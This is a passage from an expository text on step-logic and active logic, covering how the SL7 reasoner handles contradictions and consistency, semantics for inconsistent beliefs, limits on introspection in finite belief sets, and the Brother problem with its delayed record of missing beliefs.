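This is a poor outcome for a reasoner that has just seen a dry street. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept that blocking inheritance is not enough when the conflicting sentences follow from other beliefs, and that the reasoner would have to investigate those beliefs. The outcome is worse if the reasoner also believes E and E → ¬B, because it then rederives B and ¬B at every step and the contradiction never goes away.

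They also doubt that resolving a contradiction is always worthwhile. If Dudley discovers one while the train is approaching Nell, he may do best to set it aside and continue the rescue.

In classical logic, two short inferences lead from B and ¬B to any sentence D. B implies "B or D", and because ¬B rules out the first alternative, D follows. SL7 has no rule for the first inference. Its reasoner could still reach D if it believed the tautology B → (¬B → D). It would derive ¬B → D at the step after the contradiction and D at the step after that. But it would need a separate tautology for each D, and a finite belief set contains only finitely many. A contradiction in SL7 can therefore lead to some unjustified conclusions, but it cannot make the reasoner believe every sentence of the language.

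The two-step route to D works only because ¬B stays in the belief set for one step after the contradiction arises. In the later version that Goldberg and Perlis describe, the reasoner drops both contradictory sentences at the next step, so it loses ¬B just as it derives ¬B → D. Anderson and colleagues also restrict modus ponens so that the reasoner cannot use a premise while its negation is in the belief set.

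These measures apply only to direct contradictions, where one sentence is the negation of another. The sentences A, A → B and ¬B are inconsistent, but the reasoner cannot notice this until it derives B. If it lacks the rule or premise needed to derive a direct contradiction, the inconsistency can remain indefinitely. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis regard this as appropriate, since they want to model what a reasoner actually does rather than what would be valid from an outside perspective.

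### When the belief set stays consistent

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call a step-logic step-wise consistent if each belief set is classically consistent on its own. Beliefs from different steps may still conflict. For example, a reasoner can believe Now(10) at step 10 and ¬Now(10) at step 11 without being inconsistent at either step.

The consistency theorem for SL7 guarantees step-wise consistency if every observation is logically valid and none mentions Now. A sentence is logically valid if it is true under every interpretation of its non-logical vocabulary, as tautologies are.

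The proof constructs one interpretation for each step. In the interpretation for step i, Now(i) is true, K(j, 'α') is true exactly when the reasoner believes α at step j, and all other atomic sentences are false. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis then show by induction that everything the reasoner believes at step i is true in the interpretation for step i. Valid observations are true in any interpretation, and modus ponens preserves truth. Inherited beliefs and new conclusions must also remain true when the step changes. Only sentences that mention Now can change truth value, and under the conditions of the theorem, the only such belief is the clock sentence, which the reasoner replaces at every step. Since a single interpretation makes all the beliefs at step i true, they cannot contradict each other.

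The condition about Now is necessary for this argument. The sentence Now(5) → ((B → B) → Now(5)) is valid, and if the reasoner has observed it by step 5, modus ponens gives (B → B) → Now(5) at step 6. Because B → B is always true, the derived sentence is equivalent to Now(5), which is already false at step 6. The reasoner still inherits the derived sentence from then on, because it is not itself a Now sentence.

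The theorem shows that the rules of SL7 do not create contradictions by themselves. It has little bearing on useful reasoners, because a reasoner whose observations are all logically valid learns nothing about rain or trains. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis say that nearly all interesting applications involve premises that might be false.

For those cases they define a weaker property, self-stabilization. A step-logic is self-stabilizing if its belief sets eventually become and remain consistent whenever observations stop after finitely many steps, however contradictory those observations were. They conjectured in 1990 that a powerful and natural class of step-logics has this property. The 1990 rules of SL7 do not guarantee it, since a reasoner that believes A, A → B, E and E → ¬B never becomes consistent, even with no further observations.

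Without observations, an SL7 reasoner only keeps track of time. It believes only Now(1) at step 1 and only Now(2) at step 2.

### Semantics for inconsistent beliefs

The interpretations in the consistency proof form what Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call a step-model. A step-model must make all the beliefs at each step true, so a reasoner with inconsistent beliefs has no step-model. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledge that this requirement is too restrictive for step-logics, many of which are interesting because they can become inconsistent.

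Some later researchers used sets of possible worlds to describe belief in step-logic. Jago points out in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded* that the reasoners in these accounts believe every propositional tautology, so their belief sets are infinite again. He also mentions a model theory by John Grant, Sarit Kraus and Perlis in which some models contain beliefs that the reasoner could not have derived, so the three had to introduce a narrower class of "knowledge supported" models to exclude such beliefs.

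In 2008, Anderson and colleagues proposed a different way to interpret inconsistent beliefs. They suppose that a reasoner is only partly aware of its own beliefs and may not notice that the same sentence occurs in two of them. Their example is Fred, who believes that John is happy, that John is from the Midwest, and that John is unhappy if he is from the Midwest. Until Fred puts these beliefs together, the world seems consistent to him. It is as if "happy" meant one thing in the first belief and something slightly different in the third.

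An apperception function attaches numbers to the atomic sentences in the reasoner's beliefs about the world, so that two occurrences of the same sentence with different numbers count as different sentences. For any set of beliefs about the world, at least one such function makes the set consistent, since giving each occurrence its own number removes every conflict. A sentence about the world is an active consequence of the beliefs at one step if some apperception function makes them consistent and the sentence follows classically from the result, once any direct contradictions are removed. The rule that anything follows from inconsistent beliefs is not sound for active consequence. For example, ¬(A → A) does not follow from any consistent set, whatever numbers its sentences have.

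An earlier version of the theory returned all the numbers to zero after each inference, and Johan Hovold showed that this let a reasoner derive every sentence from a contradiction. For example, a reasoner might believe A, A → B and ¬B. At the first step, it treats the A in A and the A in A → B as different sentences, which makes the set consistent, and derives B → D from ¬B, where D can be any sentence. After the numbers return to zero, it treats the B in ¬B as different from the B in the other beliefs, and derives D from A, A → B and B → D. Anderson and colleagues responded by removing the automatic reset. They added that a practical reasoner could keep it, as long as it had no rule for deriving B → D from ¬B.

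For beliefs about the world, this semantics does not determine how long an inference takes. Anything that follows from them in many steps also follows in one, so any delay comes from the reasoner's particular rules. The semantics does constrain when the reasoner can correctly hold some beliefs about itself. If it believes A, E and E → ¬A at some step, it must wait two steps before it can correctly believe that it has a direct contradiction, because the contradiction does not exist until it has derived ¬A. The logic also allows some unusual sound inferences about time, such as inferring ¬Now(10) from Now(10) at the next step.

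Anderson and colleagues describe an ideal active-logic agent that draws every active consequence of its beliefs in a single step. It would then have infinitely many beliefs, violating their requirement that the belief set be finite. A practical agent draws only some of the active consequences. The semantics specifies which conclusions are permissible, and the choice of rules has to ensure that the agent draws only finitely many of them.

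### Adding one belief at a time

Jago avoids this problem by building the growth of the belief set into his models. Each model is a network of belief states, each with its own set of sentences. The reasoner has a fixed set of rules, such as "if A, then B". When it believes a rule's conditions but not its conclusion, it can fire the rule and move to a new state with exactly one more belief. If it starts with k beliefs, it has k + n after n moves, so a belief set that starts finite stays finite.

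His example is a shop program with two rules. Customers who spend more than 1,000 are premium customers, and premium customers get 10 percent off every product. The program starts with the information that Jones has spent more than 1,000 and that the shop sells an iBook and sunglasses. It first concludes that Jones is a premium customer, then derives his discount on each product, one at a time and in either order. It can therefore reach the iBook discount after two moves, and must have reached it after three.

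Step-logic cannot express this difference, because its reasoner draws all available conclusions at once. In the example with B → C and B → D, it reaches C and D together at step 3. Jago's reasoner would reach one of them first, and an observer could say which beliefs it might have by then and which it must have. The order affects only when it acquires each belief. Jago proves that any two states reachable from the same starting point can lead to states with identical beliefs.

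If the reasoner in these models starts with finitely many beliefs, its total number of beliefs also stays finite, because every new belief is the conclusion of one of its rules. The belief set stops changing when no rule can add anything. Step-logic has no such limit because its clock produces a new belief at every step. For a finite set of rules, an algorithm can decide whether a given statement about the reasoner's possible belief states can be true. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is hard to solve but its solutions are easy to check.

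Jago keeps the belief set finite by leaving out much of what SL7 includes. His reasoner never gives up a belief, even when its beliefs contradict each other. He notes that the order of the rules would matter if the reasoner could give up beliefs. Apart from its rules, it can believe only atomic sentences and their negations. Like the reasoner in SL0, it has no beliefs about what it believes.

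## Which self-knowledge a finite belief set rules out

Unlike Jago's reasoner, the reasoner in SL7 can hold beliefs about what it believes. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted such beliefs for reasoning like Moore's about his older brother: "if I do not now believe that I have a brother, then I have none". To apply this at step i, the reasoner would have to believe at that step that the sentence about the brother is missing from its current belief set. They concluded that it could not, and that it can know only that it lacked the sentence a moment ago. Their reasons concern the size of the belief set and the time it takes to examine it.

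### Infinitely many absences

The argument about size runs as follows:

1. The belief set is finite at every step.
2. The language has infinitely many sentences, so at every step there are infinitely many that the reasoner does not believe.
3. The belief that a sentence p is missing at step i has the form ¬K(i, 'p'), and each missing sentence needs its own belief of this form.
4. A belief set that contained all these beliefs about its own step would therefore be infinite, contrary to the first premise.

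Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis imagine an oracle that puts every true belief of this kind into the set for step i. Even the oracle would not help, because the resulting set would be infinite.

The same problem arises even if the reasoner's language has only one sentence about the world, C, and the reasoner does not believe C at step 1. Let N(p) stand for ¬K(1, 'p'). Since C is missing from the belief set, the oracle must add N(C). It must then leave out N(N(C)), which would now be false. Because N(N(C)) is missing, it must add N(N(N(C))), and so on without end, so one missing sentence is enough to make the set infinite.

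Their other objection is that adding "I do not believe p" changes the set that the sentence describes. At step 1 of the earlier example, the reasoner believes A, A → B and B → C. Someone who scans this set for missing sentences will find that C is missing, and so is ¬K(1, 'C'). Recording both absences adds these two sentences:

- ¬K(1, 'C')
- ¬K(1, '¬K(1, 'C')')

Adding the first makes the second false. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis object that such a procedure has no fixed set of beliefs, because it gathers some beliefs and then adds others. "Not believed at step 1" could therefore refer to the set before or after the additions.

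This ambiguity is real, but it disappears if "believed at step 1" always refers to the finished set. Adding ¬K(1, 'C') does not put C into the set, so ¬K(1, 'C') remains true. Errors arise only for sentences about other introspective sentences, and the oracle can avoid them by handling shorter sentences first, as it did with C, N(C) and N(N(C)). Its additions would then all be correct, and the only remaining objection would be that there are infinitely many.

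### Three limits

A finite belief set cannot contain all its logical consequences, because every belief set, even the empty one, has infinitely many.

The limit on positive introspection depends on how the reasoner names sentences. Suppose that a sentence's name is always longer than the sentence, as it is when the name is the sentence in quotation marks. Then a nonempty finite belief set cannot contain K(i, 'p') for every member p. If p is the longest member, K(i, 'p') cannot be in the set, because it includes the name of p and is therefore longer than p.

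A finite belief set can fall short of full self-knowledge by just one belief. For example, the set containing only A and K(1, 'A') lacks only the self-knowledge K(1, 'K(1, 'A')'). A reasoner with n ordinary beliefs can introspect through d levels with n(d + 1) sentences in all, so three ordinary beliefs and two levels take nine sentences.

A finite belief set can still have complete positive introspection if a sentence's name can be shorter than the sentence. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis treat 'p' as a constant of the formal language, and a constant can be a single symbol however long the sentence it names. Suppose the constant e names the sentence K(1, e), which means "at step 1 I believe this very sentence". A belief set containing only K(1, e) has complete positive introspection, because the sentence is itself the belief that the reasoner believes it.

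This exception doesn't extend to reasoners with beliefs about anything besides their own beliefs. Introspective beliefs about different sentences are themselves different, so a set of n beliefs needs n introspective beliefs to cover every member. These would fill the whole set, leaving no room for a belief such as "it is raining". A finite reasoner with even one belief about the weather must therefore lack at least one positive introspective belief, whatever system of names it uses.

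Negative introspection requires a different belief ¬K(i, 'p') for every sentence p missing from the belief set. A finite set cannot contain all of these beliefs, because infinitely many sentences are missing. The proof assumes nothing about the length of names, so the result holds even if sentences can name themselves. The shortfall is also much larger than for positive introspection. A set with a hundred members can record at most a hundred absences, leaving infinitely many unrecorded.

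Limiting the depth of introspection does not make the belief set finite. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each reasoner a maximum depth, which is the number of nested knowledge operators it can handle. A reasoner of depth 1 can know that it is raining and know that it knows this, but it cannot go a level further. It still knows every tautology within its depth, and whenever it does not know a sentence about the world, it knows that it does not. It therefore knows infinitely many things, including infinitely many about its own ignorance. A depth limit can make positive introspection finite for a reasoner with finitely many ordinary beliefs, but negative introspection is already infinite at the first level.

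### Finiteness does not imply delay

A reasoner with finitely many beliefs cannot know about every sentence it does not believe, because there are infinitely many of them. This does not rule out knowing that it does not now believe a *given* sentence, which requires only one additional belief. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis nevertheless conclude from the infinity of such sentences that the reasoner cannot know this about a given sentence. Their 1990 paper does not distinguish the two cases, and the examples below are not from it.

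Consider a reasoner that holds the following four beliefs at step 1:

A, A → B, B → C, ¬K(1, 'C')

The set is finite, and its last belief is a true statement about the set itself. A designer who knows the reasoner's starting beliefs could supply that belief as an observation.

The reasoner could also produce such beliefs by rule. The definition of a step-logic requires only that the inference function take a history and return a finite set. The function could first work out the usual conclusions for step i and then check a short list of sentences that matter to the reasoner. For each sentence p on the list that was missing, it would add ¬K(i, 'p') before returning the set. If C is the only sentence on the list, and the clock is left out, the result is:

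| Step | Ordinary beliefs | Beliefs about missing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A → B, B → C | ¬K(1, 'C') |
| 2 | A, A → B, B → C, B | ¬K(1, 'C'), ¬K(2, 'C') |
| 3 | A, A → B, B → C, B, C | ¬K(1, 'C'), ¬K(2, 'C') |

All the introspective beliefs are true, and at steps 1 and 2 the reasoner knows that it does not believe C at that step. A longer list would also work if it were finite and the function handled shorter sentences first. Dudley, who mainly needs to know whether he has a plan yet, could use a list of one sentence.

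The delay follows from a different premise, that the reasoner can examine only a completed belief set and needs a step to do so. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis rely on this premise when they write that "the act of scanning has changed the world", if only because it has taken time. In the example, a reasoner that scans its belief set for step 2 gets the result at step 3. By then it has derived C, so it can correctly conclude "I did not believe C at step 2" but not "I do not believe C now".

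The premise is reasonable because looking through a belief set takes work, which the inference function in the table hides by putting both the search and the inferences into one step. With a long list, the step might have to last much longer. But how much work fits into a step is partly the modeler's choice. In SL7, the reasoner already applies modus ponens to every suitable pair of beliefs in one step, and its clock belief is about the current step, not the previous one.

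Complete negative introspection would require infinitely many beliefs even if it were delayed by a step, because a reasoner would have to record at step i each of the infinitely many sentences missing from its beliefs at step i − 1. SL7 therefore restricts its delayed rule to sentences that occur within the reasoner's current beliefs. Even with unlimited memory, a reasoner would record absences a step late if it needed that step to examine its beliefs.

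### One sentence about the whole belief set

A reasoner can avoid recording each absence separately by using a general statement. At step 2 it could believe "at step 1 I believed exactly these three sentences: A, A → B and B → C". In symbols:

∀x (K(1, x) ↔ (x = 'A' ∨ x = 'A → B' ∨ x = 'B → C'))

Here x ranges over names of sentences, and the formula means that the reasoner believed a sentence at step 1 if and only if that sentence is one of the three. Since C is not among them, ¬K(1, 'C') follows, as does the corresponding formula for each of the infinitely many other missing sentences. The summary is thus a finite and complete account of the earlier belief set. The Boundedness Lemma of Drapkin and Perlis gives an outside observer of SL0 a statement of this form for every step from 2 onward, whereas here the reasoner has such a statement about its own beliefs.

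The individual absences are only implied beliefs, however. To use ¬K(1, 'C'), the reasoner must first derive it, which requires recognizing that 'C' is a different name from the three on the list.

A summary of the current step is harder to write because it must include itself. With full quotation this is impossible, since the summary would have to be longer than itself. Ågotnes (2004), in *A Logic of Finite Syntactic Epistemic States*, proves a similar result for a language that can express upper limits on what an agent knows. An agent whose beliefs are all true cannot believe of any finite list that it includes everything the agent believes. He compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because some true sentences are impossible to know.

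His example is an agent b that has only an encrypted message and a number n. If b comes to believe "I know at most the message and n", the belief is false because it is itself a third item. Adding it to the list produces a new sentence that is not on its own list, so each correction creates the same problem.

Another agent can correctly believe that b knows at most the message and n, because this belief is not part of b's belief set. Similarly, a reasoner can fully describe its own previous step. At step 2, it can list everything it believed at step 1, because the new list was not in the earlier set.

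Short names again allow an exception. Let s name the sentence "at step 1 I believe exactly A and s". A belief set containing only A and this sentence is finite and includes a complete and correct description of itself. Ågotnes's language rules this out because no expression in it can be a proper part of itself. A finite belief set can therefore hold a complete summary of the current step, and the obstacles are the way the language names sentences and the time needed to compile the summary.

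Summaries of previous steps can become expensive if the reasoner keeps them all. Suppose that its three ordinary beliefs never change and that a summary listing only them takes 10 symbols. The summary of step 2 must also quote the summary of step 1, which the reasoner held at step 2, so it takes 20 symbols. The summary of step 3 must quote both earlier ones and takes 10 + 10 + 20 = 40. Ignoring the clock and the extra quotation marks, the length of the summary of step n is:

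ℓ(n) = 10 + ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(n − 1) = 10 × 2ⁿ⁻¹

The length doubles at each step because a new summary repeats everything in the previous one and then quotes that summary as well.

If the reasoner instead numbers its sentences and lists only the numbers, the summary of step n contains three numbers for the ordinary beliefs and n − 1 for the earlier summaries:

| Step described | Symbols with full quotation | Entries with numbered sentences |
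|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 12 |
| 30 | 5,368,709,120 | 32 |

The numbers get longer as the reasoner stores more sentences, but two digits are enough for the first 99. All thirty numbered summaries together have only 525 entries. However, the reasoner must also keep a directory showing which sentence each number stands for. It cannot delete a sentence from the directory when it stops believing that sentence, because older summaries still refer to it.

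A reasoner can also quote its summaries in full if it keeps only the latest one. Each new summary then quotes one earlier summary instead of all of them, so the summary grows by 10 symbols per step and reaches 300 symbols at step 30. That summary still contains the whole history, but the account of step 1 is inside 29 layers of quotation.

### A logic of "at least" and "at most"

Thomas Ågotnes and Michal Walicki developed a general theory of statements like these. Their paper *Complete Axiomatisations of Properties of Finite Sets* uses two operators, each applied to a finite set X of sentences. "The reasoner believes at least X" is true if every sentence in X is in its belief set. "The reasoner believes at most X" is true if every sentence in its belief set is in X. If both are true, the reasoner believes exactly X.

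The only general requirement is that the belief set be finite. It may be inconsistent, and it need not be closed under even the simplest inference. For example, a reasoner may believe "p and q" without believing "q and p" if it has not yet drawn that inference.

The "at least" operator adds no expressive power, since believing at least p and q just means believing p and believing q. Ågotnes and Walicki point out in *Complete Axiomatizations of Finite Syntactic Epistemic States* that without the "at most" operator, saying that a reasoner believes at most the sentences in X would require a separate denial of belief for each sentence outside X. In an infinite language, that would take an infinitely long conjunction. The operator covers all these absences, the same ones that caused trouble in 1990, in one finite statement.

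Adding "at most" to the language also adds laws to the logic. If belief sets are arbitrary and the language can express only that a reasoner believes a given sentence, the only laws are those of ordinary propositional logic. With "at most", there are others. For example, a reasoner that believes at most p and q, and does not believe q, believes at most p. Ågotnes and Walicki give axioms from which one can prove every statement in their language that is true of all finite belief sets.

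They also show that no such system can handle every infinite set of premises, because their logic is not compact. In a compact logic, if every finite part of a collection of statements can be true, the whole collection can be true. A counterexample here is the following infinite list:

- The reasoner believes p.
- The reasoner believes that it believes p.
- The reasoner believes that it believes that it believes p.
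- And so on.

Every finite selection from this list is true of some finite belief set, but no finite belief set makes the whole list true. An ordinary proof uses only finitely many premises, so no sound system of such proofs can derive a contradiction from the list. Some infinite theories are therefore incompatible with the reasoner's finiteness even though no finite proof derives a contradiction from them.

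Ågotnes and Walicki then apply the principles K, D, 4 and 5 from the system KD45 to finite sets of stored beliefs, with these results:

| Principle | Finite belief sets that satisfy it | Do the axioms remain complete when it is added? |
|---|---|---|
| K: a reasoner that believes p and p → q believes q | Many, such as A, A → B, B | Yes |
| D: a reasoner never believes both p and ¬p | Many | Yes |
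| 4: a reasoner that believes p believes that it believes p | Only the empty set | No |
| 5: a reasoner that does not believe p believes that it does not | None | No |

Finite reasoners can therefore be consistent and closed under modus ponens, but they cannot have full introspection of either kind. The empty set satisfies principle 4 because it contains no beliefs to introspect about. It fails principle 5 because the reasoner does not believe p and has no belief about that fact.

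Closure under modus ponens is much weaker than logical omniscience, so a finite set can achieve it. Other simple inferences are more demanding. If a reasoner must believe "p and q" whenever it believes both p and q, then believing A commits it to "A and A", then to "A and A" joined to itself, and so on. As with principle 4, the only finite set that meets this requirement is the empty set.

Adding principle 4 makes the axioms incomplete because they are also valid for infinite belief sets. Every finite reasoner that satisfies the principle has no beliefs, so a complete system would prove "the reasoner believes nothing". But a reasoner with infinitely many beliefs can also satisfy the principle, and the axioms do not exclude it. Similarly, no finite reasoner can satisfy principle 5, but the axioms cannot be used to derive a contradiction from it.

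Ågotnes and Walicki warn that these results do not carry over directly to the usual modal logics of belief, where the operator has a different meaning. Their results concern the sentences a reasoner has stored at a single moment. Principles 4 and 5 require a belief set to contain beliefs about itself, and the language has no step numbers that would let a reasoner describe an earlier set instead.

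## Knowing a moment later what one did not believe

The SL7 reasoner cannot record everything that is missing from its belief set, so it records part of it, one step late. It follows this rule:

If p is not a belief at step i, but is a closed sub-formula of some belief at step i, then ¬K(i, 'p') is a belief at step i + 1.

A closed sub-formula is a part of a sentence that is itself a complete sentence without free variables. "If my parents have two sons, I have a brother" has three closed sub-formulas, the whole conditional and its two halves. Suppose that at step 1 the reasoner believes only this conditional and what time it is. At step 2 it will believe that at step 1 it believed neither that its parents have two sons nor that it has a brother. It will have no belief about whether it believed that Paris is in France.

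Every belief the rule produces is true, because the belief set for step i is complete by step i + 1 and nothing the reasoner adds later can change it.

The rule's delay gives the reasoner a finished set to examine, but infinitely many sentences are missing from that set. The restriction to closed sub-formulas keeps the number of recorded absences finite, because finitely many sentences have only finitely many parts. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis sum up this restriction in a motto, "You can't know you don't know something, if you never heard of it." In *Memory, Reason, and Time*, Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991) add that the restriction makes the reasoner more plausible as a model of a mind.

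### Sentences the reasoner has met

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis describe the closed sub-formulas of the reasoner's beliefs as approximating what it is "aware of". Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, had already proposed a logic in which a reasoner must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. A reasoner that knows p and p → q does not conclude q unless it is aware of q. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis objected that it was unclear how the reasoner could come to be unaware of q. In SL7, the current belief set determines what the reasoner is aware of, so awareness changes whenever the beliefs do. In the journal version of their paper, which has the same title, Fagin and Halpern also add time to their framework, with learning and forgetting as possible applications.

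Awareness also has a different function in SL7, where it determines which absences the reasoner records but does not limit what the reasoner can conclude. Suppose the reasoner believes at step 1 that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. "Tweety flies" is not a closed sub-formula of either belief, because the first contains only "x flies", which has a free variable. The reasoner still concludes at step 2 that Tweety flies, but it never records that it lacked this belief at step 1.

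*A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (Lorini and Song, 2022) presents a logic that also computes awareness from a stored set of beliefs instead of specifying it separately. This logic can be translated into Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness, so the two approaches are closer than the 1990 objection suggests.

A reasoner may also suspect that it is overlooking something without being able to say what. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, add quantifiers to express this because the standard propositional logics of awareness cannot. SL7 has quantifiers, so its reasoner could believe that there was some sentence it did not believe at step 1. But SL7 has no expression for having encountered a sentence, so the reasoner cannot say that there are sentences it has never encountered.

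On one of Kubyshkina and Petrolo's definitions, a person is ignorant whether p if they do not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true in some of the worlds accessible to them and false in others. William III had no concept of nuclear war, so he was ignorant whether England could avoid one. If he had reasoned by the rules of SL7, he would have had no belief on the subject and no belief that he lacked one. The two accounts are compatible because Kubyshkina and Petrolo describe a person's ignorance from outside, whereas SL7's rule determines what the reasoner can report about itself.

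SL7's rule counts only sentences that occur in the reasoner's beliefs. Grasping a topic would not be a suitable condition, because a single atomic sentence would then give the reasoner infinitely many absences to record. For Kubyshkina and Petrolo, the topic of a compound sentence combines the topics of its atomic sentences, so anyone who grasps "it is raining" also grasps "it is raining and it is raining", and so on for ever longer sentences.

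### The Brother problem

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis tested the rule on Moore's example of the man who concludes that he has no older brother because he would know if he had one. They dropped "older" and divided the problem into two parts. The reasoner must first notice, by checking its finite set of beliefs, that it does not believe it has a brother, and then infer that it has none.

Let B be "I have a brother" and P be "my parents have two sons", said by one of the sons. The reasoner has two premises:

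- P → B
- ∀x ((Now(x) ∧ ¬K(x − 1, 'B')) → ¬B)

The second premise, the brother axiom, means "if I did not believe a moment ago that I have a brother, then I have none". A more natural version would use K(x, 'B') in place of K(x − 1, 'B'), but SL7's rule never produces a belief about what is missing from the current step's beliefs.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis published summaries of three computer runs. In each, the premises arrive at an arbitrary step i, which is step 1 in the tables below. The tables list only new beliefs. In the first run, the reasoner has just the two premises:

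| Step | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), P → B, the brother axiom |
| 2 | Now(2), ¬K(1, 'B'), ¬K(1, '¬B'), ¬K(1, 'P') |
| 3 | Now(3), ¬B, ¬K(2, 'B'), ¬K(2, '¬B'), ¬K(2, 'P') |

B, ¬B and P all occur within the premises, so the reasoner records at step 2 that it believed none of them at step 1. Its beliefs Now(2) and ¬K(1, 'B') satisfy the condition of the brother axiom, so at step 3 it concludes that it has no brother.

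The reasoner keeps recording that it does not believe B, even though it now believes ¬B. These later records do not indicate ignorance. Kubyshkina and Petrolo cite several philosophers who hold that someone who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3 is not ignorant for failing to know that it is 3. At step 1, in contrast, the reasoner believed neither B nor ¬B, and at step 2 it has recorded that it lacked both beliefs.

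In the second run, the reasoner also starts with the belief that it has a brother:

| Step | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), P → B, the brother axiom, B |
| 2 | Now(2), ¬K(1, '¬B'), ¬K(1, 'P') |

Because B was in the belief set at step 1, the reasoner does not derive ¬K(1, 'B'). Without that formula, the brother axiom yields nothing, and the reasoner keeps B. It does not derive K(1, 'B') either, since these rules include no positive introspection. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis say that a designer could add positive introspection through additional axioms.

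One less obvious consequence of the rule is that its results can satisfy its own condition. At step 2 of the first run, the belief ¬K(1, 'B') contains the sentence K(1, 'B'), which the reasoner does not believe. Taken literally, the rule requires the reasoner to record at step 3 that it did not believe K(1, 'B') at step 2. The published summaries leave such beliefs out. If the reasoner keeps them all, its belief set stays finite, because the rule covers only sentences the reasoner has met, but it grows quickly. The reasoner has 3 introspective beliefs at step 2, 9 at step 3 and 20 at step 4. The number then slightly more than doubles at every step and reaches 2,814 at step 11.

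The other consequence is that a sentence that appears only in quotation marks is not a sub-formula, because 'B' is, strictly, a name. This does not matter in the Brother problem, where B also appears unquoted. But the premise "if I did not believe a moment ago that Tweety cannot fly, then Tweety flies" mentions "Tweety cannot fly" only by name. On the strict reading, unless the reasoner met that sentence elsewhere, it would never record the sentence's absence and so would never conclude that Tweety flies.

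### When the belief arrives late

In the third run, the reasoner starts with P and P → B. It does not yet believe that it has a brother, but it can infer this in one step.

| Step | New beliefs | Believes B? | Believes ¬B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), P → B, the brother axiom, P | No | No |
| 2 | Now(2), B, ¬K(1, 'B'), ¬K(1, '¬B') | Yes | No |
| 3 | Now(3), ¬B, ¬K(2, '¬B') | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Now(4), Contra(3, 'B', '¬B') | Yes | Yes |
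| 5 | Now(5), Contra(4, 'B', '¬B') | Yes, derived again | No |

At step 2 the reasoner derives that it has a brother (B) and also records that it did not believe B at step 1. Both beliefs are true, but the brother axiom applies to the second, so at step 3 the reasoner falsely concludes that it has no brother (¬B). It notes the contradiction at step 4, and at step 5 it inherits neither B nor ¬B.

B is nevertheless in the belief set at step 5, because the reasoner still has P and P → B and derives it again. To derive ¬B again, it would have needed both Now(4) and ¬K(3, 'B') at step 4, but it lacks ¬K(3, 'B') because it believed B at step 3. The old record ¬K(1, 'B') is still there, but it satisfied the axiom only at step 2. The reasoner stays consistent from step 5 onward.

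The philosopher John Pollock calls such reasoning "diachronically defeasible", meaning that a conclusion can lose its justification as reasoning continues, without any new observation. The reasoner here observes nothing after step 1. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis point out that a theory that describes only the final set of conclusions could reproduce the first two runs, given a suitable way to introspect. In the third run, a contradiction would arise, and the final set would contain every sentence of the language.

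B survives because its premises have no step numbers and remain usable, whereas the evidence for ¬B has expired. The reasoner does not weigh one body of evidence against the other. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues concede in *Active Logics* that the case works out "somewhat fortuitously".

A small change to the example, which is not among the published runs, produces a much worse result. Suppose that the reasoner does not believe P, but meets its brother at step 2 and so observes B:

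| Step | What happens | Believes B? | Believes ¬B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | It observes B and records ¬K(1, 'B') | Yes | No |
| 3 | It derives ¬B from that record | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | It notes the contradiction | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | It inherits neither sentence | No | No |
| 6 | It records ¬K(5, 'B') | No | No |
| 7 | It derives ¬B from the new record | No | Yes |

The reasoner has met its brother but ends up believing that it has none. B came from a single observation, so nothing restores it after the contradiction, and the reasoner then treats the absence of B as evidence against B. Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis describe an earlier program that could avoid this because it labels each belief as an observation or a deduction, and so can prefer what it has observed. SL7 does not label its beliefs this way.

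### Time stamps and the dangling time parameter

The third run depends on the step numbers in the reasoner's introspective beliefs. If the reasoner recorded only "I do not believe B", the record would become false once it derived B, and it would have to find and remove the record. The belief ¬K(1, 'B') stays true, so the reasoner can keep it, just as it keeps its Contra sentences. At step 5 it correctly believes both that it has a brother and that it did not believe so at step 1.

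A permanent record of this kind is dangerous if the reasoner forgets that it is old. The brother axiom prevents this by requiring that the absence be from the step just before the current one. But the protection depends on how the axiom is worded. In classical logic, the axiom is equivalent to this sentence:

∀x (Now(x) → (¬K(x − 1, 'B') → ¬B))

"If X and Y, then Z" and "if X, then if Y, then Z" have the same logical consequences. But a step-by-step reasoner handles them differently, because the second lets it use X first and store "if Y, then Z".

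With the reworded axiom, the reasoner in the third run believes Now(2) at step 2, so at step 3 it derives the conditional ¬K(1, 'B') → ¬B, which means "if I did not believe at step 1 that I have a brother, then I have none". The conditional no longer contains Now, so the reasoner inherits it like any other belief. At step 4 it combines the conditional with the true record ¬K(1, 'B'), which it still has, and concludes ¬B, one step later than with the original axiom.

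This time the false conclusion persists. The reasoner notes the contradiction at step 5 and inherits neither B nor ¬B at step 6, but it derives both again at that step and every later one, from premises it still holds. It therefore keeps treating B's absence from its beliefs at step 1 as evidence against B, although it has believed B since step 2.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the number 1 in the stored conditional a dangling time parameter. It stood for the previous moment until the reasoner separated it from Now(2). They mention that it would be safer to replace the axiom with a special inference rule that derives ¬B directly from Now(i) and ¬K(i − 1, 'B'), since the reasoner would then have no conditional to take apart. They still prefer the axiom, because a reasoner can examine and question a sentence it believes but not a rule built into its inference function. In 1990 they were looking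 for a solution that did not depend on the wording of each axiom, perhaps through stricter limits on inheriting beliefs about time.

### What the delay costs

The delay adds one step. If the reasoner could record absences immediately and the axiom referred to the current step, it would conclude in the first run that it has no brother at step 2 instead of step 3. In the third run, it would falsely draw the same conclusion at step 2, just as it derived B, and would lose it at step 4. The conflict would still occur, but one step earlier.

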